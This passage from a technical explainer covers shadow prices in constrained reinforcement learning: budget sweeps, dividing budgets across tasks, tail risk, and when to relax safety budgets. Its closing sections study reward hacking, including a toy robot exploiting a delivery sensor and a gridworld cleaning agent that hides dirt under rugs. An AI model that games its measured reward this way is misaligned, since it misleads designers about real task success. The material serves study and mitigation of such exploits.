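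Placing the budgets further apart makes the ratio less noisy, but it also makes the slope more likely to change between them. Suppose that the reward has a standard deviation of 3 across seeds and that the designer trains ten seeds per budget. The difference between the two average rewards then has a standard error of 3 × √(2/10), or about 1.3. The ratio has a standard error of about 0.27 if the budgets are 5 units apart and about 0.09 if they are 15 units apart.

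The check can also reveal that training has failed. In Ant, one of the running tasks of Spoor and colleagues, two of their three training methods earned less at a cost limit of 400 than at a limit of 25. One of them, for example, earned 2,727 at 400 and 3,387 at 25. The true V never falls as the budget grows, so the runs at the looser limit did not find policies as good as ones that were already available. When the ratio is negative like this, training needs to be improved before anyone estimates a price.

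If the measured ratio is positive but disagrees with the multipliers, the designer can train once more with every reward doubled. A true price would double, so a multiplier that stays the same has passed through some form of reward scaling, and the designer must either find the scale factor in the code or use the measured ratio instead. Each run by Spoor and colleagues took about 23 processor-core hours, so measuring the ratio with ten seeds at each of two budgets would take about 460 core-hours, less than a tenth of the compute for their full sweep of one task. The measured ratio also reflects how much the chosen network and algorithm can gain from a larger budget.

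## How can the price be used to choose or divide a budget?

Prices can help a designer choose a cost budget or divide one among several tasks. Plotting the best reward at many budgets shows where the slope, which is the price, drops, and that is a natural place to set the budget. If several tasks share a budget, the best division gives them all the same price. Training a single policy that takes the budget as an input can replace many training runs. An agent that uses several resources can have a multiplier for each. Experiments have shown that dividing a budget well raises reward. The evidence is thinner for language-model agents, whose developers call the multipliers prices but judge them mainly by how well the agents perform.

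### Tracing the frontier

To sweep over λ, a designer picks a list of penalties, trains an agent on r − λc for each one, and plots each agent's reward against its cost. With 25 penalties and ten seeds, as in the study by Spoor and colleagues, that takes 250 training runs for one task.

For the three-speed robot, most of those runs would be redundant. If training is exact, the 12 penalties below 1 all produce fast driving, the 7 between 1 and 4 produce medium speed, and the 5 above 4 produce slow driving. At the remaining penalty, exactly 1, medium and fast driving tie.

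Trying more penalties would not add more points. Training at a fixed λ in effect finds the budget d′ that maximises V(d′) − λd′. Along a straight piece of V with slope s, this quantity changes at the rate s − λ, so its maximum on the piece is at one end unless λ = s. If λ = s, all points on the piece tie, and training may return any of them.

The three corners are still enough to draw the whole curve, because V is straight between them. The robot can reach any budget in between by mixing neighbouring policies.

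Five training runs are enough to find every corner of the frontier. The designer trains once with λ = 0, which gives fast driving (cost 4, reward 8), and once with a very large λ, which gives slow driving (cost 1, reward 2). The line joining these two points has slope 2, so the next run uses λ = 2. It produces medium speed (cost 2, reward 6), which lies above the line and is therefore a new corner. The lines from this corner to slow and fast driving have slopes 4 and 1. Runs at λ = 4 and λ = 1 find nothing better than the known points, so the frontier is complete. In general, a frontier with K corners takes 2K − 1 runs.

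Larger tasks can have far more corners. *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) computes V exactly for a simulated online shopper who moves between 15 states of interest in a product. The cost is the advertiser's spending, and the reward is the value of the customer minus that spending. Over 50 steps, V averaged 3,066 straight pieces per state. An approximation with 481 pieces had a maximum error of 0.21, at a point where the true value was about 59. With that many pieces, V is almost a smooth curve, so a sweep over λ covers it well.

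A sweep over d trains one agent per budget, each with its own learned multiplier. It can reach any point on the frontier, and the multiplier at each budget can be compared with the measured slope. But runs with a budget below d_min are wasted, and the last policy of a run may be one of the two corner policies instead of their mixture. The λ sweep is therefore better for finding the shape of V, and the d sweep is better for producing a policy that meets a particular budget.

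A sweep over λ takes less computation if each run starts from the previous agent. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, point out that a network trained on r − λc has to relearn all its value estimates after a large change in λ. Their method estimates future reward and future cost separately and applies λ only when it chooses an action. Each new λ still needs some further training, because the estimates describe the behaviour of the policy that produced them.

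A sweep over λ can miss good policies if the agent cannot mix policies. Suppose the robot must keep one speed forever and has a fourth speed, with cost 3 and reward 6.5. At a budget of 3 this speed is the best choice, because medium earns only 6 and fast exceeds the budget. But its penalised reward, 6.5 − 3λ, is never the highest, because medium beats it when λ is above 0.5 and fast beats it when λ is below 1.5, so only a sweep over d would find it.

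### Where to stop on the curve

The three-speed robot's curve changes slope at d = 2, where the price drops from 4 to 1. That is the right budget for any designer who is confident that avoiding a unit of cost is worth between 1 and 4 units of reward, even without an exact figure. A designer who values avoided cost at 0.5 should choose d = 4, and one who values it at 10 should choose d = 1.

A smooth curve has no such point, although a plot may seem to show one. For the agent with V(d) = √d, suppose the designer picks the budget where the curve rises at 45 degrees on a square plot. That budget is d = 0.25 if both axes run from 0 to 1, but d = 0.0625 if the plot covers only budgets up to 0.25 and rewards up to 0.5. The designer should therefore compare the curve's actual slope with what a unit of cost is worth.

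This comparison is easy when reward and cost share a unit. Boutilier and Lu plot the value of 1,000 simulated customers against the total advertising budget and call it a "sweet spot" curve:

| Total budget | Expected value | Gain per extra unit of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 2.70 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 0.48 |

The values are already net of the money spent, so more advertising pays for itself as long as the gain is positive, and the advertiser can keep spending until the curve is flat. In safe reinforcement learning, the cost measures harm and the reward usually measures something else, so the designer has to decide how much reward justifies a unit of harm.

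### Dividing one budget among tasks

Suppose the three-speed robot shares a cost budget of 3 with a second task. The second task earns no reward at zero cost, 3 units of reward per unit of cost up to a cost of 1, and 0.5 per unit after that. The robot needs at least 1 unit of the budget because its safest behaviour, slow driving, costs 1.

| Robot's share | Second task's share | Robot's price | Second task's price | Total reward |
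|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 3 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

With an equal split, the robot's price is 4 and the second task's price is 0.5, so moving a small amount of budget to the robot gains 4 per unit there and loses 0.5 per unit on the second task. With 2.5 units for the robot, the second task has the higher price and budget should move back. No transfer helps when the robot has 2 units and the second task has 1, because any price from 1 to 3 is optimal for both. If the total then grows slightly, the extra goes to the robot and adds 1 per unit. If it shrinks slightly, the cut comes from the second task and loses 3 per unit.

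A designer can find this division by working out V for each task and then handing out the budget in order of slope. After its minimum of 1, the robot's next unit is worth 4, so it comes first. The second task's first unit is worth 3, so it comes next and uses up the budget. This greedy rule is optimal because each task's slope only falls as its budget grows. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) proves the same falling slopes for one part of a larger system in which the controller can't observe every state. The drawback is that every task needs its own curve. Tracing 20 tasks with 10 penalties each takes 200 training runs, before repeating any with different seeds. *Solving Truly Massive Budgeted Monotonic POMDPs with Oracle-Guided Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection to an earlier method, which had to solve every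 component again for each budget value.

The other way is to train each task on its own r − λc with a shared λ, and have the dual update compare the sum of the costs with the total budget. At λ = 2, the robot chooses medium speed, and the second task uses exactly one unit of cost, because its first unit adds more than 2 to the reward and its second adds less. The costs sum to 3, which equals the total budget, so λ doesn't change. This takes one training run for all the tasks, but it gives the division for only one total budget.

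Both methods require the tasks' rewards to be in the same unit. If the designer divided the second task's rewards by 4, its first unit of budget would be worth 0.75, less than the robot's last unit, and the robot would get the whole budget. Choosing how to scale the rewards therefore means deciding how much each task matters.

### A thousand customers and one advertising budget

Treating tasks as separate decision problems that interact only through a shared resource goes back at least to *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues, 1998). Boutilier and Lu apply this idea to advertising with the greedy rule. They first compute V for one customer in every state, working backwards from the last step, which requires a known model of how customers behave. This took about 18 minutes for the 15-state shopper and five and a half hours for a model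 with 1,469 states. Dividing the budget among the 1,000 customers then took about 1.5 milliseconds for each total budget.

Compared with giving every customer the same amount, the greedy division earned 8 to 13 per cent more across four total budgets when customers were spread evenly over the shopper model's 12 non-terminal states. On a model with about 452,000 states, learned from a real advertiser's records, it earned up to 6.5 per cent more. Advertising changed behaviour less in that model, so there was less to gain from choosing whom to advertise to.

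The division limits expected spending, but actual spending varied widely. In one run with an allocation of 10 per customer, about a third of the customers cost more than 10, and the standard deviation of spending per customer was 15. Total spending exceeded the budget in 13 of 30 simulations, once by 11.7 per cent. Holding each customer strictly to the remaining allocation cut the value to between a third and a half of its previous level, because a good plan spends little on most customers and a lot on the few who show interest.

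Boutilier and Lu also tried dividing the remaining money again after every step. This never exceeded the total budget in 100 simulations of the shopper, and it earned about as much as the original plan or slightly more. On the advertiser's model it also prevented overspending, but it earned 10 to 12 per cent less.

They don't claim that their original division is optimal for the customers taken together, because one customer's plan cannot react to another customer's behaviour. But when the limit is on expected total spending, separate plans can do as well as a joint policy, because each customer's occupancy measure under any joint policy can also be produced by a policy for that customer alone. Reacting does help when the total is a hard limit, since money that one customer leaves unspent can then go to another.

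### Spreading a budget over time

A budget can also be divided among time periods. *Flexible Budgets in Restless Bandits* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Killian and colleagues, 2023) studies a health programme that can contact only a few patients each week. Such problems are called restless because patients' conditions change whether or not anyone contacts them. The usual model fixes the budget at B contacts every week. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues instead allow FB contacts over a window of F weeks and choose each week's share b_t through training.

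Each week has a multiplier λ_t, and the pooled budget has a multiplier μ. The weekly share appears in the Lagrangian only in the term

(λ_t − μ) b_t.

If λ_t is above μ, a larger share for that week raises the Lagrangian, so the week's budget grows and its price falls. If λ_t is below μ, the week's budget shrinks. At the optimum, every week that gets some budget has λ_t = μ, and a week whose price stays below μ gets none. This is the equal-price rule for tasks, applied to weeks.

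They tested the method on three simulated problems with ten patients or items and a budget of one intervention per round. In one problem, patients at risk of dropping out never return once they have left, so several urgent cases can fall in the same week. A five-round window gave up to 24 per cent more reward than a fixed budget in that problem. In a maintenance problem where an item can decay beyond repair, a ten-round window gave 72 per cent more. In a problem with only two states, the gain was 11 per cent and faded as the number of patients grew. The running time grows linearly with the window's length, but roughly with the square of the number of patients.

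These experiments measured reward and running time, so they show that pooling helps but not whether the learned prices were equal. The method also uses one multiplier per week for all possible patient conditions, which makes the problem easier to solve but gives only an upper bound on the achievable reward. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues warn that if the resource is staff time, full flexibility could put all the work into one long shift. They suggest setting a minimum and maximum share for each round. If a round were at either limit, its price would no longer have to match the others.

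### One policy for many budgets

A single training run can replace a sweep if the policy takes the budget as an input. The algorithm draws a random budget at the start of each training episode, and the policy receives the remaining budget at every step. After training, the designer runs the policy at each budget and estimates the price from pairs of nearby budgets, as with separately trained agents. Ten seeds need ten training runs regardless of how many budgets the designer tests, though each run may take longer than training a policy for a single budget.

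The constraint must hold at each budget separately. Suppose the robot trains half the time with a budget of 1.5 and half with 3, and a single multiplier keeps the average cost at 2.25. The algorithm then divides the total cost so that the price is the same under both budgets, and the robot incurs a cost of at least 2 under each. It therefore exceeds the budget of 1.5 and offsets the excess by staying below the budget of 3. A separate multiplier for each training budget prevents this. With exact training, the multipliers would equal the slopes of V, which are 4 at a budget of 1.5 and 1 at a budget of 3.

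The policy also needs a rule for updating the remaining budget. Subtracting each cost as it occurs works if the outcome of every action is certain. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, show why it fails otherwise. Suppose the budget is 3, and an action costs 1 and is equally likely to lead to a state where the future cost can be zero or to one where it must be at least 3. Ignoring discounting, the lowest expected total cost is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the action is within the budget. But subtraction leaves 2 in either state, which is too little in the second.

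Their remedy is to learn Q_C(s, a), the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s, and V_C(s), the lowest expected future cost from s. The agent may take only actions with Q_C(s, a) at or below its current budget δ. The budget at the next state s′ is then

δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a)) / γ.

So each next state gets the minimum budget it needs plus the remaining slack. In the example, the slack is 0.5 and the two states get budgets of 0.5 and 3.5. These average 2, which is what remains after the action's cost of 1. The update makes the expected total cost match the original budget. In a task without randomness, it reduces to subtracting the action's cost from the budget, adjusted for discounting.

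The method learns from recorded data without a multiplier, and the trained policy accepts any budget. Brahmanage and Kumar tested it on grid worlds, standard offline benchmarks and ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, where it learned from vessels' recorded positions. They report that it matched or outperformed the best existing methods while staying safe. Without a multiplier, a designer would get the price by comparing the rewards at neighbouring budgets.

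Brahmanage and Kumar's update rule gives every next state the same slack, regardless of reward. An agent following it may therefore earn less than the best policy within the budget, but its training avoids the instability of learned multipliers. Boutilier and Lu's dynamic programme instead gives budget first to the next states where each unit adds the most reward, which equalises prices across the possible futures of one agent. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy chooses the next budget along with each action.

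A policy that receives the budget as input may still exceed it. Kwon and colleagues trained sequence models on recorded behaviour from an expert that searches for a hidden goal while avoiding costs. In one version the expert's starting budget was always the largest allowed, and in the other it varied. Varied budgets gave the model more diverse examples in all five environments, but they improved both reward and cost at test time in only two. When they added their test-time multiplier, average cost fell in all five environments and average final reward fell in four.

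### Prices in language-model agents

Language-model agents work through a task in many turns, each of which uses tokens of text, calls to outside tools, or steps in an environment. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete everyday requests by writing code. The agent received its total and remaining budget at every turn. They trained a separate policy for each resource, and each policy worked across many budget sizes.

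Untrained models often failed to finish within the budget even though they could see it. Of the eleven training rewards compared, those that penalised overspending improved this substantially, and the improvement carried over to budget sizes that the agents had not seen in training. A penalty that rises gradually after the limit most often gave the highest success at a given budget, while a fixed score of −1 for any overspending generally gave the best compliance.

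Two of the eleven rewards use a learned price for each training budget, which grows with how often the agent exceeds that budget. This differs from the shadow price of a token, because a multiplier on the frequency of overspending can at best measure how much task success the agent would gain if it were allowed to overspend slightly more often. Lamb and colleagues also cap the price, in one version at 1, so that a successful run over the budget never scores lower than a failed run within it. At the cap, the price shows only that overspending is still too frequent. A designer can estimate what a thousand more tokens are worth by running the trained agent at two token budgets and comparing the success rates.

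The question-answering agents of Zhao and colleagues have one multiplier per resource. They also let the user set a limit on each resource or fix its price, without retraining. A user who fixes the price in effect chooses the slope and lets the system choose how much of the resource to use. On questions that require combining two facts, the system's exact-match accuracy was 39.3 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing retrieval system, and its delay was 18.6 per cent lower.

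This result shows that the whole system works well, but not whether each multiplier equals the gain from a larger budget. The sweeps by Zhao and colleagues come closer to testing that. When they tightened the limit on steps, the delay fell and accuracy changed little or not at all, so the price of steps was close to zero at those limits. A proper test would compare that measured price with the learned multiplier for steps. It would need no new training, because the agents already accept different limits for each question.

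### When one budget changes the price of another

With several budgets, loosening one can raise or lower the price of another. Suppose the three-speed robot also uses energy, at 1, 2 and 4 units per step for slow, medium and fast driving, and its energy budget is 1.7. With a hazard budget of 1.5, only the hazard budget binds, so its price is 4 and the price of energy is zero. If the designer raises the hazard budget to 2, the robot can use only the first 0.2 of the increase before it reaches its energy budget. Its reward rises from 4 to 4.8, a gain of 0.8 rather than the gain of up to 2 possible at a price of 4. Energy now has a price of 4 and the hazard budget has a price of zero. The price of energy rose because faster driving uses more of both budgets.

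The opposite happens when one resource can replace another. Suppose slow driving earns 2, and the robot has two ways to earn 6: a shortcut that uses 1 unit of hazard budget and a fast detour that uses 1 unit of battery. If the budgets are 0.5 for hazards and 0.3 for the battery, the robot uses one or the other in 80 per cent of its steps and earns 5.2, and both prices are 4. If the hazard budget rises to 0.8, the robot can avoid slow driving altogether. The reward rises to 6 and both prices fall to zero, so the battery's price drops even though its budget is still 0.3.

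Concavity restricts only part of this behaviour. If one budget grows and the others stay fixed, its own price cannot rise. The gain from changing several budgets at once is at most the sum of each price times the change in its budget. In the energy example, raising both budgets to 2 gains this maximum, 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 = 2. Raising only the hazard budget gains 0.8, so the energy increase adds 1.2 even though the price of energy was zero at the start. Where V is smooth, the effect of the hazard budget on the price of energy equals the effect of the energy budget on the price of hazards, because both are the same second derivative of V.

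Language-model agents are likely to show both patterns. An agent needs tokens to read the result of each search, but a longer chain of reasoning may sometimes replace a search. Zhao and colleagues found that moving budget from reasoning within each step to more interaction raised accuracy at the same number of tokens, so an extra token was more valuable when used for interaction. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each resource, so their experiments could not show how a token budget affects the price of a tool call.

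Measuring cross-effects with ordinary sweeps takes many training runs. Three resources with five budget levels each make 125 combinations, or 1,250 runs with ten seeds. Brahmanage and Kumar extend their method to several costs by giving the policy the remaining budget for each one, so ten training runs, one per seed, could cover the same grid. The designer would then run each trained policy at all 125 combinations and use the differences between neighbouring combinations to estimate each price and how it changes with the other budgets.

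## Is a high price a good reason to relax a safety budget?

A high price λ* is a good reason to review a safety budget, but before relaxing it, a designer also needs to know how much the extra harm matters, who would suffer it, and whether the reward measures what the designer wants. If the reward has a loophole, λ* can be high because exploiting the loophole earns a lot of reward, and relaxing the budget then makes the agent worse at its real task. A price on expected cost also doesn't capture the risk of rare disasters.

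### The exchange rate inside a budget

Suppose a designer sets the three-speed robot's budget at 1.5 because that sounds cautious. The price there is 4, so the designer has implicitly valued a unit of avoided cost at 4 units of reward. If asked directly, they might give a very different value, and the budget should then change. The main reason to check prices is that they let the designer see this judgement and disagree with it.

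Comparing prices also reveals inconsistent budgets. Suppose the same robot works at two sites, with budgets of 1.5 and 3 and prices of 4 and 1. The designer then gives up four times as much reward to avoid a unit of harm at the first site as at the second. Loosening the first budget to 1.625 and tightening the second to 2.5 keeps the total reward at 11 and cuts the total cost from 4.5 to 4.125, so relaxing the budget with the higher price here lets the designer reduce harm overall.

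Researchers commonly use one safety budget for very different tasks. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), for example, applies a budget of 25 to all eight of its simulated tasks, although a running robot earns returns in the thousands and a robot that pushes a box earns less than 1. The shared budget implies inconsistent exchange rates between return and cost across the tasks, and nobody chose those rates.

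One objection is that a budget need not express an exchange rate. It may sit at a saturation point of the kind Ray and colleagues describe, below which reducing harm further brings no benefit. If each unit of harm above 1.5 matters as much as 10 units of reward, then 1.5 is the right budget at any price up to 10. Similarly, a designer means to keep a legal limit or a promise to the people nearby even when doing so gives up a lot of reward, and λ* then measures how much reward is given up per unit of harm avoided, at the margin.

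An infeasible budget is different because no policy can keep it. Ding and colleagues tested this case with a simulated robot that had to spend a minimum time in each of two areas and was rewarded for time in a third. They deliberately set the minimum times too high to achieve. A method without relaxation produced a robot that never monitored the third area and still missed the minimum times, while their resilient method, which loosens constraints in return for a stated penalty, produced one that covered all three areas.

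An infeasible budget justifies loosening only as far as the minimum achievable cost. If the three-speed robot has a budget of 0.9, the designer must accept a cost of 1 or leave the robot switched off. If the designer then raises the budget from 1 to 2 because the price there is 4, that is a separate decision, and the infeasibility of the original budget doesn't justify it.

### Putting a value on the harm

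The price measures only the reward gained by loosening the budget, so the designer still has to put a value on the added harm. In resilient constrained learning, the approach of both Ding and colleagues and Hounie and colleagues, the designer states this value as a relaxation cost h(u), a penalty for loosening the budget by u. Training loosens the budget until the marginal relaxation cost, the extra penalty per unit of further loosening, equals the price. Suppose the robot's budget before any relaxation is 1.5 and h(u) = αu², so the marginal relaxation cost is 2αu. The budget then settles at 1.75 if α = 8 and at 2.5 if α = 0.5. The specification problem remains, because a designer who found it hard to choose the budget d now has to choose α.

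An advantage of using h is that the designer must state a value for harm, which a bare budget leaves unstated. A rough value may be enough, since every α from 1 to 4 gives the robot the same budget, 2. But this is because V has a kink at d = 2. On a smooth curve, every change in α would change the budget.

Another approach puts the value of harm directly into the objective. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximises the expected outcome minus β times the rate of harm, where harm is judged against a reference action, such as the one an existing policy would take. The paper describes β as a risk-aversion factor, and it acts as a fixed exchange rate between outcome and harm that somebody has to choose.

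### Loosening the constraints that bind hardest

With several constraints and a relaxation cost of α_i u_i² for each, the marginal relaxation cost of each constraint equals its price when the relaxation is

u_i = λ_i / (2α_i),

where λ_i is the price at the relaxed budget. If every α_i is the same, the constraint with the highest price gets the most relaxation. A price is high where breaking the rule pays best, which may be exactly where the rule is needed. A speed limit costs a delivery robot most on the routes where speeding saves the most time, and this says nothing about how many people walk there.

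Results from Hounie and colleagues show who can lose when constraints are relaxed. They trained one image classifier on data held by many clients, with a constraint that no client's loss should exceed the average by more than a small margin. The constraint was hardest to satisfy for clients with more examples of rare classes, and the resilient method relaxed it most for them. The table compares the resilient method with the strictly constrained one, with clients ranked by accuracy under each method. The imbalance ratio describes how unevenly the classes occur.

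| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Share of ranks that improved | Largest gain, points | Largest loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 20 | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 |

Relaxing the constraint gives most client ranks a small gain and a few a large loss, although the constraint was there to protect the clients at the bottom. Hounie and colleagues intend this, because they want to stop a few outliers from holding back everyone else. They also found that strict constraints can generalise badly. Without relaxation, some outlying clients violated the requirement by more on test data. So a strict constraint may protect the weakest clients less than it appears to during training.

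A steeper h limits the effect. When Hounie and colleagues raised α, the relaxations shrank towards zero, but average performance fell. A designer can also give a vital constraint its own larger α_i. Making α_i ten times larger cuts the relaxation by at most a factor of ten, because the price rises as the budget tightens. No finite α_i makes the relaxation exactly zero while the price is positive, so a designer who wants an absolute ceiling has to impose one separately.

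For some harms, the budget should perhaps be zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that a positive budget confuses the specification of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. They accept positive budgets for costs such as wear or battery use. For catastrophic costs, they propose a training method without a multiplier. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in one step, which leaves some freedom to improve the reward. They prove that, in finite problems where a zero-cost policy exists, an idealised version reaches zero cost and the best reward possible at that cost. Where no such policy exists, it converges to the minimum achievable cost, and someone must still decide how much harm to accept.

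### Rare disasters

Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has four times the budgeted cost. *SteinGate* (2026) also criticizes budgets on expected cost for this reason.

The dual update uses only the mean cost, so the price doesn't depend on whether that cost comes from many small harms or a few large ones. Suppose the designer raises the budget on this task from 10 to 11. The agent could use the extra unit by adding a cost of 1 to every episode, or by having one more episode in a hundred with a cost of 100. If both earn the same extra reward, the price is the same.

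A common measure of the tail is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share of episodes. In the example above, the CVaR for the worst tenth is 100. Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on navigation tasks and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. On PointGoal1, CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the budget of 25, but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher mean cost, 47, but averaged 110 in its worst tenth, so choosing by mean cost alone would have favored the policy with the worse tail.

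Setting a budget on the tail itself would remove this problem, but training often fails to meet such a budget. On the same task, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint. None of the 17 settings they plotted, including one unconstrained, brought the worst tenth within 25, and the return fell towards zero as the penalties grew. Results were much better on four running tasks. An algorithm that penalises the predicted worst costs kept the tail within budget on every seed in three of them and on four of five seeds in the fourth. In single-seed tests, an ordinary Lagrangian method with a tighter budget on the mean also produced safe tails. A designer who worries about the tail can therefore try tightening the budget on the mean first.

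Tetteh and Fleming found that tail control worked where a policy could often produce episodes that were both safe and high in return. They warn that this is only an association. Tail control worked only on running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so another difference between the two groups could explain the result.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in navigation. It applied CVaR constraints to single time steps and recorded no cost in four navigation tasks. The constrained agent earned 11 to 65 per cent of an unconstrained agent's reward in three of the tasks and more than the unconstrained agent in the fourth. But these figures average only the last 10 episodes. If one episode in ten were a disaster, ten episodes would contain none about 35 per cent of the time.

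A tail budget also makes λ less reliable as a price. Suppose the designer limits the average cost of the costliest half of the three-speed robot's steps. With a limit of 3.9, the robot drives fast in 47.5 per cent of its steps and at medium speed in the rest, and it earns 6.95. Near this limit, the price is 0.5 reward per unit of budget, so a further 0.1 of budget should add at most 0.05. But raising the limit to 4 increases the reward to 8, a gain of 1.05, because the whole costliest half can then be fast, and the other half can be fast too without raising the costliest half's average.

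The usual limit on the gain fails because V is no longer concave. Writing β for the share of worst cases, Lee and colleagues introduce a threshold t and replace each step's cost c with

t + max(0, c − t) / β.

For a fixed t this is an ordinary CMDP, and its multiplier is a price in the usual sense. With β = 0.5 and t = 2, the robot's three speeds cost 2, 2 and 6, so moving from medium to fast earns 2 more reward for 4 more units of cost, the rate of 0.5 found above. The designer or the algorithm must also pick the best t, which in the example switches from 2 to 4 at a limit of 4. Lee and colleagues show that their Lagrangian method is exact if Slater's condition holds for a range of thresholds around the best one. They leave open whether full duality holds in general.

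### When the reward is wrong

So far the measured reward has matched what the designer intended. Now the three-speed robot gets a fourth action, an exploit such as spinning on a sensor that counts deliveries. It has a measured reward of 20, a true reward of 0 and a cost of 5 per step. For each of the other three actions, the measured reward equals the true reward.

The exploit's reward is so high that mixing it with slow driving beats every other way to use the budget. The graph of V becomes a straight line from slow driving (cost 1, reward 2) to the exploit (cost 5, reward 20), with a slope of 18/4 = 4.5. Even medium speed is no longer part of the best mix, because at its cost of 2 the line gives a higher reward, 6.5.

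| Budget d | Price without exploit | Price with exploit | Measured reward with exploit | True reward with exploit | True reward without exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 to 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 8 |

At a budget of d = 3, the price rises from 1 to 4.5 and the measured reward from 7 to 11. The robot now uses the exploit in half of its steps and drives slowly in the other half, so its true reward falls from 7 to 1. A designer who relaxes the budget to 5 because the price is high gets a measured reward of 20 and a robot that does nothing useful. Between budgets of 1 and 5, each extra unit raises the measured reward by 4.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

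The size of the price does not show whether the robot is using the exploit. An honest robot with a budget of 1.5 has a price of 4, nearly as high as the exploiting robot's, and a larger budget really does help it. The price can also be low when the robot is using the exploit. If the exploit cost only 1 per step, the robot would use it all the time at every feasible budget, V would be flat at 20, and the price above d = 1 would be zero.

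Checking the reward against existing behaviour can miss the flaw too. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition of hackable rewards in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses in its proofs. A proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The measured and true rewards agree on every step the honest robot takes at d = 3, so they correlate perfectly. But training on the measured reward produces a robot with a true reward of 1 instead of 7.

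A cost that counts only the exploit works better than the general budget. Suppose d stays at 3 and the robot may use the exploit in at most 10 per cent of its steps. It then spends the rest of its time at medium and fast speeds, with a measured reward of 8.1 and a true reward of 6.1. The price of the hazard budget returns to 1. The price of the new cap is 11, the highest so far, but loosening the cap lowers the true reward by 9 per unit. *IR³* (2026) proposes a cap of this kind for language models. It estimates how much of the reward comes from exploits, sets a ceiling on that part, and enforces the ceiling with a dual update. A high multiplier there would mean that exploits add a lot of measured reward, so it would be a reason to keep the ceiling.

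### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) studies a loophole of this kind in a trained agent. A simulated robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. The measured reward counts the cells that look clean to a cheap sensor, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Covering dirt therefore raises the measured reward but leaves the true reward unchanged.

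Tests of two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts confirmed the loophole. The policy that always covered dirt averaged a sensor score of 24.0 with no deliveries, while the one that always delivered averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries. Osei then trained a small neural network on the sensor reward alone, and a second one with a cost of 1 for each covering and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end of the 40-step episode.

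| | Sensor reward only | With cost on exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Coverings | 2 | 0 |
| True deliveries, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

Both agents got the same sensor score, so the designer could not have told from the measured reward alone which one was cleaning. This supports using a cost that targets the exploit, but the evidence is thin. The second agent trained with a fixed penalty of λ = 2 and no cap. It also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations and the true reward fell back towards that of the first agent, so the demonstrations may account for much of the gain. The comparison uses a single layout and one final run per agent.

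The paper's theoretical result is more useful for thinking about caps. Every unit of dirt that the sensor stops seeing has either reached the bin, gone under a rug or stayed in the robot's hold. Over an episode, therefore,

gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost.

If a rule stops the robot after K exploits in each episode, the number of deliveries is at least the gain in sensor score minus K. With K = 1, a robot that makes three more cells look clean has delivered at least two units. Osei derives this guarantee but doesn't test it with a trained agent. The guarantee also limits only the gap between the two rewards, so a robot that does nothing satisfies it.

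The same equation shows that the sensor gain equals the number of deliveries when K = 0, so the best measured result is also the best true one. Covering dirt never helps the robot deliver more, so any further gain from a larger K comes from hidden dirt. A positive shadow price on this cap therefore always measures the gain from hiding dirt. This result depends on the dirt having only these three possible outcomes, and Osei warns that other environments may lack such an exact equation.

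The experiment also shows that a summary can easily miss an exploit. The paper describes the second agent's final behaviour as free of both exploits but records a cost of 1 for that agent. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have ended the episode with dirt still in its hold.

### What to check before relaxing

The designer can check whether the reward is valid by using the same two runs at nearby budgets that measure the price. The designer can watch what the agent does with the extra budget and score both policies with a measure that training did not use, such as a person's count of the dirt in the bin. For the robot with the exploit, increasing the budget from d = 3 to d = 3.2 raises the measured reward by 0.9 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. If the measured and true rewards move in opposite directions, the designer should fix the reward or cap the exploit and leave the budget alone.

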